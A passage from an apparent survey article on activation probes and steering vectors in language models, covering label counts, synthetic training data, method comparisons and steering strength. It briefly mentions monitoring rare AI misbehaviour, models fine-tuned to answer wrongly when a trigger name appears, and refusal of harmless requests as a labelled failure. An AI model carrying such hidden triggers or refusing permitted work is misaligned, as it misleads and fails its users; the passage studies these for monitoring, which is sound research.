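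They also repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, most clearly in the range from 1 to 10. There were exceptions, such as on text messages, where probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat those on the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Getting more from the same positives

If real positives are scarce, a language model can generate synthetic ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave 1 to 10 real spam emails to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it for new ones in batches of at most five. Each request included all the emails generated so far and asked for messages with a different structure. A program rejected exact duplicates.

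Doubling the number of positives by adding synthetic emails written by GPT-4o mini raised AUROC by an average of 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling the positives worked best. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made most probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. The researchers read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to each other, so the probes had probably begun to learn GPT-4o mini's style.

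Probes that compared each email with the class averages lost the most from heavy expansion, presumably because a hundred similar emails pull the positive average toward themselves. Autoencoder probes kept improving even at tenfold and twentyfold expansion. Rare misbehaviour by an AI model poses a further problem, which Tyagi and Heimersheim also raise. If only the misbehaving model can write convincing examples of its misbehaviour, people can't easily check them.

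Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask the model about the concept before reading its activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to each text and fitted the probe to the activations at the last token after the question. They tested this on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Adding the question improved the probes, most of all when there were few positive examples.

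However, the question requires running the model again on every text, and anyone who can do that could instead read the model's answer, which needs no labels. Tillman and Mossing found that reading the answer was a strong baseline that probes could beat only with enough training data. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the answers, and for harassment and violence, more examples tended to make them worse.

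### Why some concepts need more examples

The experiments so far give no indication of how many examples a new concept will need. Checkervarty compared three concepts with the same type of probe and the same four language models writing the training data:

- **High-stakes:** the user's situation is one where a lot depends on the outcome.
- **Harmful:** the assistant's reply could lead to a person being harmed.
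- **Instruction:** the assistant's reply does what the user asked.

The fourteen test collections contain 6,462 conversations in total. The first two concepts have four collections each, and the third has six. Each collection contains a different kind of conversation. The high-stakes collections, for example, include medical transcripts and records of an AI using software tools. Most of the harmful collections and all of the instruction collections pair two replies to the same request, so a probe can't succeed on those pairs by recognising the topic.

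The main probe read layer 32 of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Checkervarty trained it on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive, with eight random selections at each size. Some sets came from a general prompt that only defined the concept. Others came from a detailed prompt that also described each kind of conversation in the tests. With detailed prompts, the average AUROC over the four writing models was:

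| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 110 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The high-stakes curves saturated at 110 to 170 examples and the harmful ones at 110 to 350. No instruction curve saturated before 350, and two of the four were still rising at 590. The median number of examples needed for half the gain was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. With 80 real conversations, the instruction probe was also the furthest below its score with the largest available set, at 0.18, compared with 0.06 for high-stakes and 0.02 for harmful.

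These numbers are imprecise. With eight selections per size, the error in each step of a curve is 0.005 to 0.01, about as large as the 0.01 threshold that defines saturation, so a saturation point could easily be off by one step. For about a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The difference between 22 and 164 is more reliable than either number because the order of the concepts stayed the same when the prompt changed and, with minor exceptions, when the model changed. Instruction still required the most examples on three smaller models, and on the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, the instruction probe never learned the task.

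The count of 22 also leaves out the labelled conversations used to decide when to stop training. Checkervarty stopped each run when performance peaked on a separate set of real conversations from the same sources as the tests. These sets contained 290 conversations for harmful, 404 for instruction and 1,908 for high-stakes. Someone without such a set would need another rule for when to stop, and might need more synthetic examples to do as well.

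The half-gain size depended much less on which model wrote the data than on the concept. The exception was the instruction concept, where the choice of writing model mattered about as much as the kind of conversation. With 590 detailed examples, the instruction probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 0.71 on data from Nemotron 3 Ultra. With a general prompt and Llama 3.3 as the writer, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.57 at 10 examples to 0.78 at 80, then fell to 0.71 at 590. The probe may have learned patterns specific to Llama 3.3's writing, as with the heavily expanded spam sets.

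### The coverage test

Instruction needs more data than the other concepts. Its tests cover six kinds of conversation, while theirs cover four, but this could account for at most a factor of 1.5 in the data needed, unless examples of one kind are also less useful for detecting the others.

Checkervarty tested this by tagging every training example with its kind. For each target kind, the test compares the learning curves of probes trained on that kind alone, on the whole mixed set, and on the mixed set without that kind. All three curves are scored on the target kind. The ratio R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the target kind alone. If examples of every kind improve the probe equally, R is 1. If the other kinds don't improve it at all, R is 6 for a mixture of six equally common kinds, because only one example in six is useful.

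The transfer AUROC, T, measures the same thing without learning curves. It is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of example and tested on the other kinds from the same source. The table gives medians for synthetic examples, with those for real examples in brackets. Because each column is a separate median, R is not exactly the quotient of the two columns before it.

| Concept | Half-gain size, target kind only | Half-gain size, mixed set | R | Gain kept without the target kind | T |
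|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 1.2 (1.5) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 2.1 (2.5) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Instruction | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 5.3 (4.7) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

Within one kind of conversation, the three concepts need similar numbers of examples, but they differ in how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in examples needed between instruction and the other two concepts with synthetic data, and 66% with real data.

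A probe may fail to transfer between kinds of example that share a label but little else. The six kinds of instruction failure include refusing a harmless request, answering the previous question again instead of the new one, and contradicting a document the user supplied. A probe trained on real refusals performed close to chance on the other five kinds. By contrast, a medical emergency and a risky software command both involve serious consequences, and Gemma apparently represents them similarly enough for one probe to detect both.

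We can't predict transfer from the angles between directions. Checkervarty computed a difference of means for each kind and found the directions about as close to perpendicular for high-stakes as for instruction. Yet the direction from one high-stakes kind had a median AUROC of 0.95 on the others. This fits the theory section, where a direction 66 degrees from the true one could still separate the classes almost perfectly. None of 118 properties of the test collections, including how easy each one is to learn from its own examples, predicted a collection's half-gain size better than its concept did.

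### Estimating the number before generating the data

A practitioner can measure transfer on a small synthetic set before paying for a large one, and needs no data from actual use. The steps are:

1. List the K kinds of input that the concept covers.
2. Have a language model write positive and negative examples of each kind, and record the kind of every example.
3. Fit a probe to one kind and compute its AUROC on the others. Repeat this for every kind and take the median as T.
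4. Estimate the ratio with R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T), which gives 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is no better than guessing.
5. Multiply R by the half-gain size for a single kind, which was 7 to 17 in Checkervarty's experiments.

Suppose a hospital lists four kinds of urgent query (breathing problems, infections, medication mistakes and suicidal thoughts) and measures a T of 0.75. R is then 2.5, and with 10 examples per kind the half-gain size is about 25. If the learning curve has a k between 1 and 2, the hospital will need between 75 and 225 examples, spread over all four kinds, to get 90% of the possible gain.

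The formula is a straight line between its two extremes, with nothing fitted to the data. Its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 test collections with real examples, but for only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. For the instruction concept, synthetic examples gave an estimate of 3.0 when the true median was 6.3. Synthetic conversations of different kinds probably resemble each other more than real ones do, because one model wrote them all. This makes transfer look too good, so an estimate from synthetic data is better treated as a minimum. The check also does not cover kinds of query left off the list, and Checkervarty tested it on only three concepts.

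### Ten examples per dataset

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction that separates true from false answers in Llama 2. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on 8 datasets from three other types, such as summarising news articles. Accuracy was about 70% with 800 training examples per dataset and about the same with only 10, which is less surprising given how many kinds of data the probes were trained on.

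Ten examples from each of 41 datasets still add up to 410 examples, and these cover far more kinds of question than most small sets do. Liu and colleagues also used another 100 labelled validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the network to read. Variety mattered much more than volume. When they trained on TruthfulQA alone, logistic regression was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% of the time on the eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy with the difference of means fell from 77% to 51%. Accuracy on new types of task generally rose as they added more types to the training data.

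Tyagi and Heimersheim counted only positives and trained on one kind of text, the office email. Checkervarty counted both classes, so a half-gain size of 7 to 11 within one kind of conversation means about four to six positives. All three experiments are consistent with needing a handful of positives for each kind of input, although that many brings a probe only part of the way to its best performance. The total is small for a concept like high-stakes, where training on one kind of input also works for the others, but is in the hundreds for one like instruction-following. A hospital with forty labelled queries about chest pain may therefore have more than it needs for that topic, but those examples may do little to help a probe with queries about suicidal thoughts.

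Synthetic examples also tend to stop improving a probe before it reaches the performance that real examples give. In Checkervarty's coverage test, real examples of the target kind took the probe to an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on every collection, while synthetic ones levelled off at a median of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept. A few real labels can close part of such a gap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on synthetic conversations and raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the data it would monitor, and to over 0.97 with 256.

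## Comparisons of methods on the same small training sets

Someone with a hundred labelled examples must choose a method for computing a direction from them. Several groups have compared methods by fitting them to the same examples and scoring them on the same tests.

### 144 examples per concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these comparisons, tested a dozen ways of detecting a concept in text, using two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts for each of the four layers. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 negative examples, shared by all the concepts, were Gemma's own answers to other instructions.

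The test set had about 72 texts per concept and included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in another sense. For a concept like river banks, a hard negative might discuss a bank that lends money.

| Method | What it learns from | Average AUROC | Range over the four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 |
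| One direction trained to detect and steer | 144 labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.869–0.966 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | no labels | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 144 labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 |
| Word counts, no activations | 144 labelled texts | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 144 texts, labels ignored | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 |
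| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | no labels | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 |
| PCA on the positives | 72 positives | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 |

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the top three methods. The ranking changed little when they added 3,600 negatives, which reduced the positives to about 1% of the texts. So with 144 examples, the method with nothing to tune did as well as the alternatives.

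A classifier that used only word counts came within 0.03 of the best method, so most of these concepts must be fairly easy to recognise from vocabulary. GPT-4o mini also wrote the training positives but not the training negatives, so a direction could pick up its style along with the concept. The hard negatives guard against this to some extent, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. AxBench is good evidence about concepts that show in word choice, but weaker evidence about a concept like urgency, where "swollen" can appear in both an emergency and a routine question.

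One version of PCA did poorly because it used only the positives, and subtracting their average removes the shift that PCA should find. The other version pairs texts at random, so about half of the pairs have the same label and their differences contain no concept shift. Neither result is evidence against PCA on well-matched pairs.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of candidate features from unlabelled text. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, so a user can look up a concept instead of labelling examples.

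Looking up features this way gave an average AUROC of 0.695. The same autoencoders reached 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the 144 labels to find the feature that best separated the examples, so most of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong feature. The test concepts came from the automatic descriptions, so an inaccurate description produced test texts that the feature would not detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the descriptions tend to be about single words rather than abstract ideas. Anyone who has the labels to select a feature can instead compute a difference of means, which scored slightly higher and needs no autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that autoencoder probes added nothing on average at any training set size.

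In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had undersold sparse autoencoders. Their experiments measure steering instead of detection, but they also turn on how to choose a feature. They made several changes to the set-up:

- **Names:** They named features after the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the name "baseball" if it is active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others.
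- **Selection:** They used only tags with enough posts (they settled on a threshold of 50), dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.
- **Strength:** They chose the steering strength separately for each match, from 20 values.
- **Autoencoders:** They used sparser ones, with only about ten features active at a time, at layers 17 and 32 of the larger Gemma model.

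With tags from several of the sites, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, but prompting remained better. The new names probably account for most of the improvement. In Jørgensen and Hansen's checks, the sparser autoencoders made little difference, and filtering for effect on the output helped only modestly. They also say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so the experiments may not differ in this respect.

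The reply shows that some autoencoder features steer well. It is less convincing as a comparison with simple methods, because Jørgensen and Hansen took those methods' scores from AxBench instead of refitting the methods to the new concepts. The new concepts seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Their procedure also keeps only the 50 best matches, so a hospital that needs a direction for urgency might not find one among them. The tags are also labels, which Stack Exchange users supplied for free.

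### Nonlinear predictors and the claim of 64 prompts

The Recursive Feature Machine of Beaglehole and colleagues, a nonlinear predictor, is the most elaborate method in these comparisons. They claim in their paper's introduction that it can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that a later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in February 2026, and that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

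Most of the detection scores required far more than 64 labels. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four tests about hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. The method that combines layers also learns from the validation examples, which are labelled too.

| Test | Training + validation examples | PCA on pairs | Logistic regression, one layer | Linear regression, one layer | Recursive Feature Machine, one layer | Best combination of layers |
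|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 3,997 + about 2,000 | 77.3% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, general queries | 3,997 questions and answers + about 2,250 general | 80.1% | 71.0% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| FAVA, longer passages | 7,000 + 360 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild, six kinds of query | 300 + 250 | not applicable | 67.9% | 68.6% | 70.2% | 66.7% |

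In the first row, logistic regression on one layer did slightly better than the nonlinear predictor. In the second row, where the directions came from one kind of text and were tested on another, the nonlinear predictor was 11 points more accurate. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction. The logistic probe's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was only 0.24. A probe can score that badly because its threshold is far too high for the new texts. Comparing AUROCs would have shown how much of the gap was due to the direction.

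The last row has the smallest stated training set, and its best combination of layers was 3.5 points below the best single layer. Each test contained only 50 queries, and accuracy varied by about five points or more between random splits, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Still, a method that fits a predictor at every layer and then another on top has more parameters to fit from the same labels, which probably lowers its accuracy with only 300 examples.

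On TruthGen, a test of truthfulness with 2,000 training and 1,500 validation examples, the three single-layer methods had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.89 for the same model. On AgentHarm, a test for harmful requests, the nonlinear predictor had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for linear regression and 0.56 for logistic regression. Beaglehole and colleagues trained and tuned those probes on AgentHarm's validation set but do not give its size. On Gemma 2, logistic regression and the nonlinear predictor tied at 0.74.

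None of these detection tables includes the difference of means, so someone with 64 prompts can't tell from them whether the more complex methods would do better.

### Pairs without labels

Labels can also be left out of the fitting altogether. Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns and colleagues used to look for truth, needs only pairs. Each question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", after the correction for those two words that the first section described. A linear probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimises the average over all the pairs of

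(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The final score for "Yes" is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋. The loss is the same if every probability is reversed, so a few labels are still needed to decide which end of the direction means "true".

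The main objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. For example, a probe that outputs 1 and 0 for questions that mention Paris, and 0 and 1 for all others, has a loss of zero. The same is true for any other yes-no property of a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) made this argument formally in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They also added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, and found that the method could detect the added word instead of the answer.

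Small sets make the problem worse. With fifty pairs and 4,096 activations, almost any way of sorting the questions into two groups gives a loss close to zero, so the loss can't distinguish the grouping that corresponds to truth from the others. The grouping that training finds depends on its starting point and on which distinctions are most prominent in the activations.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared seven probing methods, including contrast-consistent search, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether a probe could still recover the right answer. Logistic regression on labelled pairs did best. Pairs are useful with or without labels, but one label per pair rules out most of the unwanted solutions, and labelling fifty pairs is not much work.

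### When the wording changes

A probe trained on tidy prose may later be applied to hurried notes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured how much this change in style degrades a probe for whether a medical answer is correct. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair four times, as textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand, and casual internet writing.

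The probes were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions (800 labelled statements) and tested on the other 100 questions in all four styles, on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook wording, which fell by an average of 0.095 in the other three styles. The drop for the difference of means was 0.075.

Clinical notes account for nearly all of this gap. Averaged over the four models, the difference of means scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression on these notes, which adds about 0.023 to the average over the three styles. The two methods were roughly tied on the other two styles. The comparison may slightly favour logistic regression, because Mishra and colleagues computed the difference of means at the layer where logistic regression did best on textbook wording.

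They suggest that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe rely too heavily on textbook wording. But a stronger penalty moves the logistic direction toward the difference of means, which did better here, so a penalty that was too weak seems a more likely cause. Alternatively, the correlations the probe uses to cancel noise may be different in clinical shorthand, so that using them adds noise instead. Refitting the probe with a range of penalties would test both explanations.

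Changing the examples helped more than changing the method. Mishra and colleagues kept the number of questions the same but trained logistic regression on equal shares of all four styles. AUROC on clinical notes rose by 0.122 for one model and 0.127 for another, while AUROC on textbook wording fell by at most 0.03.

The probes transferred better across medical specialties than across question sets. Training on seven specialties and testing on eight others lowered AUROC by 0.03. Moving the textbook probe to another set of exam questions lowered it by 0.12, and moving it to MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, lowered it by 0.21. On MedMCQA the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, which is little better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the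 drop comes from how the exam writers construct wrong answers. The probe may partly detect what a typical wrong answer looks like in one exam.

A nonlinear probe gained only 0.037 on average. The probes tended to classify correct statements containing a negation as incorrect, a failure other researchers had found earlier in truth probes. For the two largest models, asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score required no labels and came within 0.01 of the logistic probe.

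### Similar scores from different directions

Two methods with the same AUROC may still disagree about individual texts. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) examined this for rhetorical questions in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. They used two datasets, one of Twitter posts with 3,200 training examples and one of Reddit comments with 384. They took activations from Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and used PCA to reduce them to 64 numbers per text.

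On the Twitter data, logistic regression and an SVM reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9, while the difference of means reached roughly 0.8. On the smaller Reddit set, the two classifiers did only slightly better than the difference of means. On each dataset, the two classifiers gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The cosine similarity between their directions and the difference of means was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter and about 0.5 on Reddit.

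These differences matter to anyone who reviews only the highest-scoring texts. Yao and colleagues compared the top 20% of texts under each method and found an overlap of about 0.25, meaning the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on either. In the Reddit test set, where each list has 97 texts, that means about 39 are on both, compared with about 19 expected by chance. The methods agreed much more on which questions were least rhetorical, with an overlap of about 0.5.

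Directions learned from the Reddit collection also separated the classes in the Twitter collection, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8, although the cosine between directions from the two collections was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The texts ranked highest by the Reddit difference of means tended to be long arguments in which a question introduces the next step, while those ranked highest by the Twitter one tended to be short retorts such as "Wait, what?" The top 1% of Reddit texts averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction.

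Yao and colleagues conclude that the models represent rhetorical questions along several directions. The examples support this, but there are other reasons to expect low cosines. A classifier finds a filter and the difference of means finds a pattern, so the two directions can differ even for a single concept. Directions fitted to a few hundred examples also contain sampling error, as the theory section showed. Fitting the same method to two random halves of the Reddit data would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling error.

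The results were different for images. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 pictures of each concept and 60 random pictures to compare the difference of means with an SVM on eight image networks. On the seven where the SVM finished in reasonable time, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.03, and the average cosine between their directions was between 0.81 and 0.90. The difference of means changed much less when they replaced the random pictures, with an average cosine of 0.60 to 0.83 between the old and new directions, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM.

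### Sample size, confounding and shift

The number of examples per activation probably explains much of the disagreement between these two studies. A classifier needs many examples for each activation to learn how the activations vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues had 120 pictures and well over 100,000 activations, so the SVM had little to learn from and stayed close to the difference of means. They report that full LDA was less accurate in the same setting. Yao and colleagues had 50 Twitter posts for each of their 64 compressed activations, and the classifiers did better.

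This suggests that compressing the activations with PCA first could let a classifier work with fewer labels. PCA needs no labels, so someone with a hundred labelled texts and thousands of unlabelled ones can fit it on all of them. Yao and colleagues found that compression to 64 dimensions changed the AUROC of the difference of means by less than 0.01. The number of dimensions should stay well below the number of labelled examples, because LDA can do worst when the two are equal.

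When a concept is confounded with another, a classifier can find a better direction than the difference of means if the training set contains a few exceptions. In the invented network from the first section, one activation is 1 for urgent texts and the other is 3 for medical texts, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose nine of ten urgent examples are medical, and one of ten calm examples is medical. The difference of means is (1, 2.4), which scores a calm question about a tumour marker at 7.2 and an urgent text about a kitchen fire at only 1. An SVM fitted to the same twenty examples finds (1, 0), because the two exceptions lie on the boundary's margin and count as much as the rest. In a real network with thousands of noisy activations, two exceptions would help much less, and matched pairs are a safer remedy.

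The evidence on distribution shift is mixed. The difference of means held up better on clinical notes, and the nonlinear predictor did better on HaluEval's general queries. But when Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA alone and tested on other datasets, logistic regression and the difference of means both did little better than chance. The gains from a better method were also much smaller than the 0.21 that Mishra and colleagues lost by moving to another exam. With a few dozen labels, it makes sense to start with the difference of means and spend the remaining effort on covering more of the texts the probe will be used on.

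## Tests that change the model's activations along the direction

A network may not use everything that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose one activation is 1 for every urgent text and 0 for all others, but the next layer multiplies it by zero. A probe would detect urgency perfectly, yet changing that activation would have no effect on the output. The TCAV score uses gradients to test whether the network relies on a concept, but gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. A more direct test is to change the activations by a larger amount and see what the network does.

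If a is an activation vector and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, the two basic changes are:

- adding the direction: a ← a + αv
- removing the direction: a ← a − (a·v)v

The steering strength is α, and a negative α pushes the activations away from the concept. Adding the direction tests whether more of it is enough to change the behaviour, and removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A network that stores the same information along a second direction may behave normally after the removal, so unchanged behaviour does not rule out that the network relies on the concept.

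*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone. The two can give different results. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe could read how expert the model's audience was, but steering along the probe's direction did not change the model's answers. Examining the probe's weights may not be enough to show which features affect the model's behaviour either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe into sparse-autoencoder features and disabled some of them. Disabling features chosen by how they activate, as well as by the probe, flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as disabling those closest to the probe's direction.

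### From one pair of prompts to many

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts and adds it while the model writes. A single pair also differs in wording and other details, and all of this goes into the vector. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues extended the method to many pairs, as contrastive activation addition. For a behaviour such as short-sightedness, it works as follows:

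1. Take a question with two lettered answers, such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Write it out twice, once ending in the letter of the short-sighted answer and once in the other letter.
2. Record one layer's activations at the final letter of each version and subtract the second vector from the first.
3. Average these differences over all the questions.
4. Multiply the average by the chosen strength and add it to that layer's output at every step of generation.

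Step 3 produces a difference of means on matched pairs. The short-sighted answer should be A about as often as B; otherwise the direction will also represent the letter.

### Choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what α does in a simplified language model. Each possible next word z has a slope M(z), which measures how much more likely the word is after the positive examples than after the negative ones. Steering with a difference of means changes its probability from p(z) to a value proportional to

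p(z) × exp(αM(z))

Suppose a model is about to say when a patient should see a doctor and has only three options: "eventually" with a slope of 0, "soon" with a slope of 2, and "now" with a slope of 3.

| Strength α | "eventually" | "soon" | "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

A strength of 2 is reasonable. It puts 91% of the probability on the two urgent words, and either word can still be output. At 4, the model would output "now" almost regardless of the rest of the sentence, and real output tends to become repetitive.

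Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As the strength increases, the word with the highest slope keeps gaining probability, the one with the lowest keeps losing it, and every other word rises to a peak and then falls. Words outside the concept peak at a lower strength than words in it, which leaves a useful middle range of strengths. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that no context mixes concepts, but experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions. The peaks also depend on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input.

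A steering strength that works for one model can be useless for another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per activation was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore add α‖a‖v to each activation vector a, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. With an α of 0.1, the added vector is one tenth as long as a.

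### Prompting beat steering on AxBench

Wu and colleagues also used AxBench to test whether directions from their small training sets could make Gemma 2 bring a concept into its answers. For each concept they steered the answers to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on half of the instructions, and scored the method on the other half. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

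3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that is full of the concept but only partly relevant and fluent (2, 1, 1) scores 1.2. A relevant, fluent answer that mentions the concept awkwardly (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5. The rule therefore penalises pushing too hard.

| Method | Average score (0–2) | Range over the four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698–1.075 |
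| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 0.580–0.641 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.401–0.633 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.158–0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.140–0.191 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.132–0.186 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.091–0.108 |

The linear probe and the difference of means were nearly tied at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Using labels to choose autoencoder features made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

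The difference of means may have done poorly partly because it captured GPT-4o mini's style along with the concept, so adding it also pushed Gemma toward that style. Even so, if a concept can be described in a sentence, putting that sentence in the prompt is worth trying before steering.

### The best detector is not the best steering vector

Each method in AxBench used its own best steering strength, so the methods may have disturbed the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences by the same amount. They computed the directions using LDA with different constants added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the directions ranged from a filter to the difference of means.

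The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at ten depths in each. In 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, model and depth, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but the gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering were matched. The difference of means is therefore a sensible default for steering, though not always the best choice.

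*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions in which a change has a large effect on later layers. The restricted probes steered much better than the original ones, often about as well as the difference of means, and their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The original probes evidently steered poorly in large part because they included a component that has little effect on later layers.

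Steering can also change how a model answers without changing its factual knowledge. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one on another attempt.

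### Stable directions that steer unreliably

More examples make a direction more stable, but not necessarily more effective. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (February 2026), Joschka Braun applied contrastive activation addition to 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions per behaviour.

Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs per behaviour, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the same 500 and computed a direction from each. For most behaviours, the cosine between these directions and the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Drawing the sets from the reference pairs slightly inflates these figures. Under the assumptions of the cosine formula in the theory section, a measured 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87 with the true average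 difference.

Steering with 250 pairs still made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. Two measures, both computed from the training pairs, predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer:

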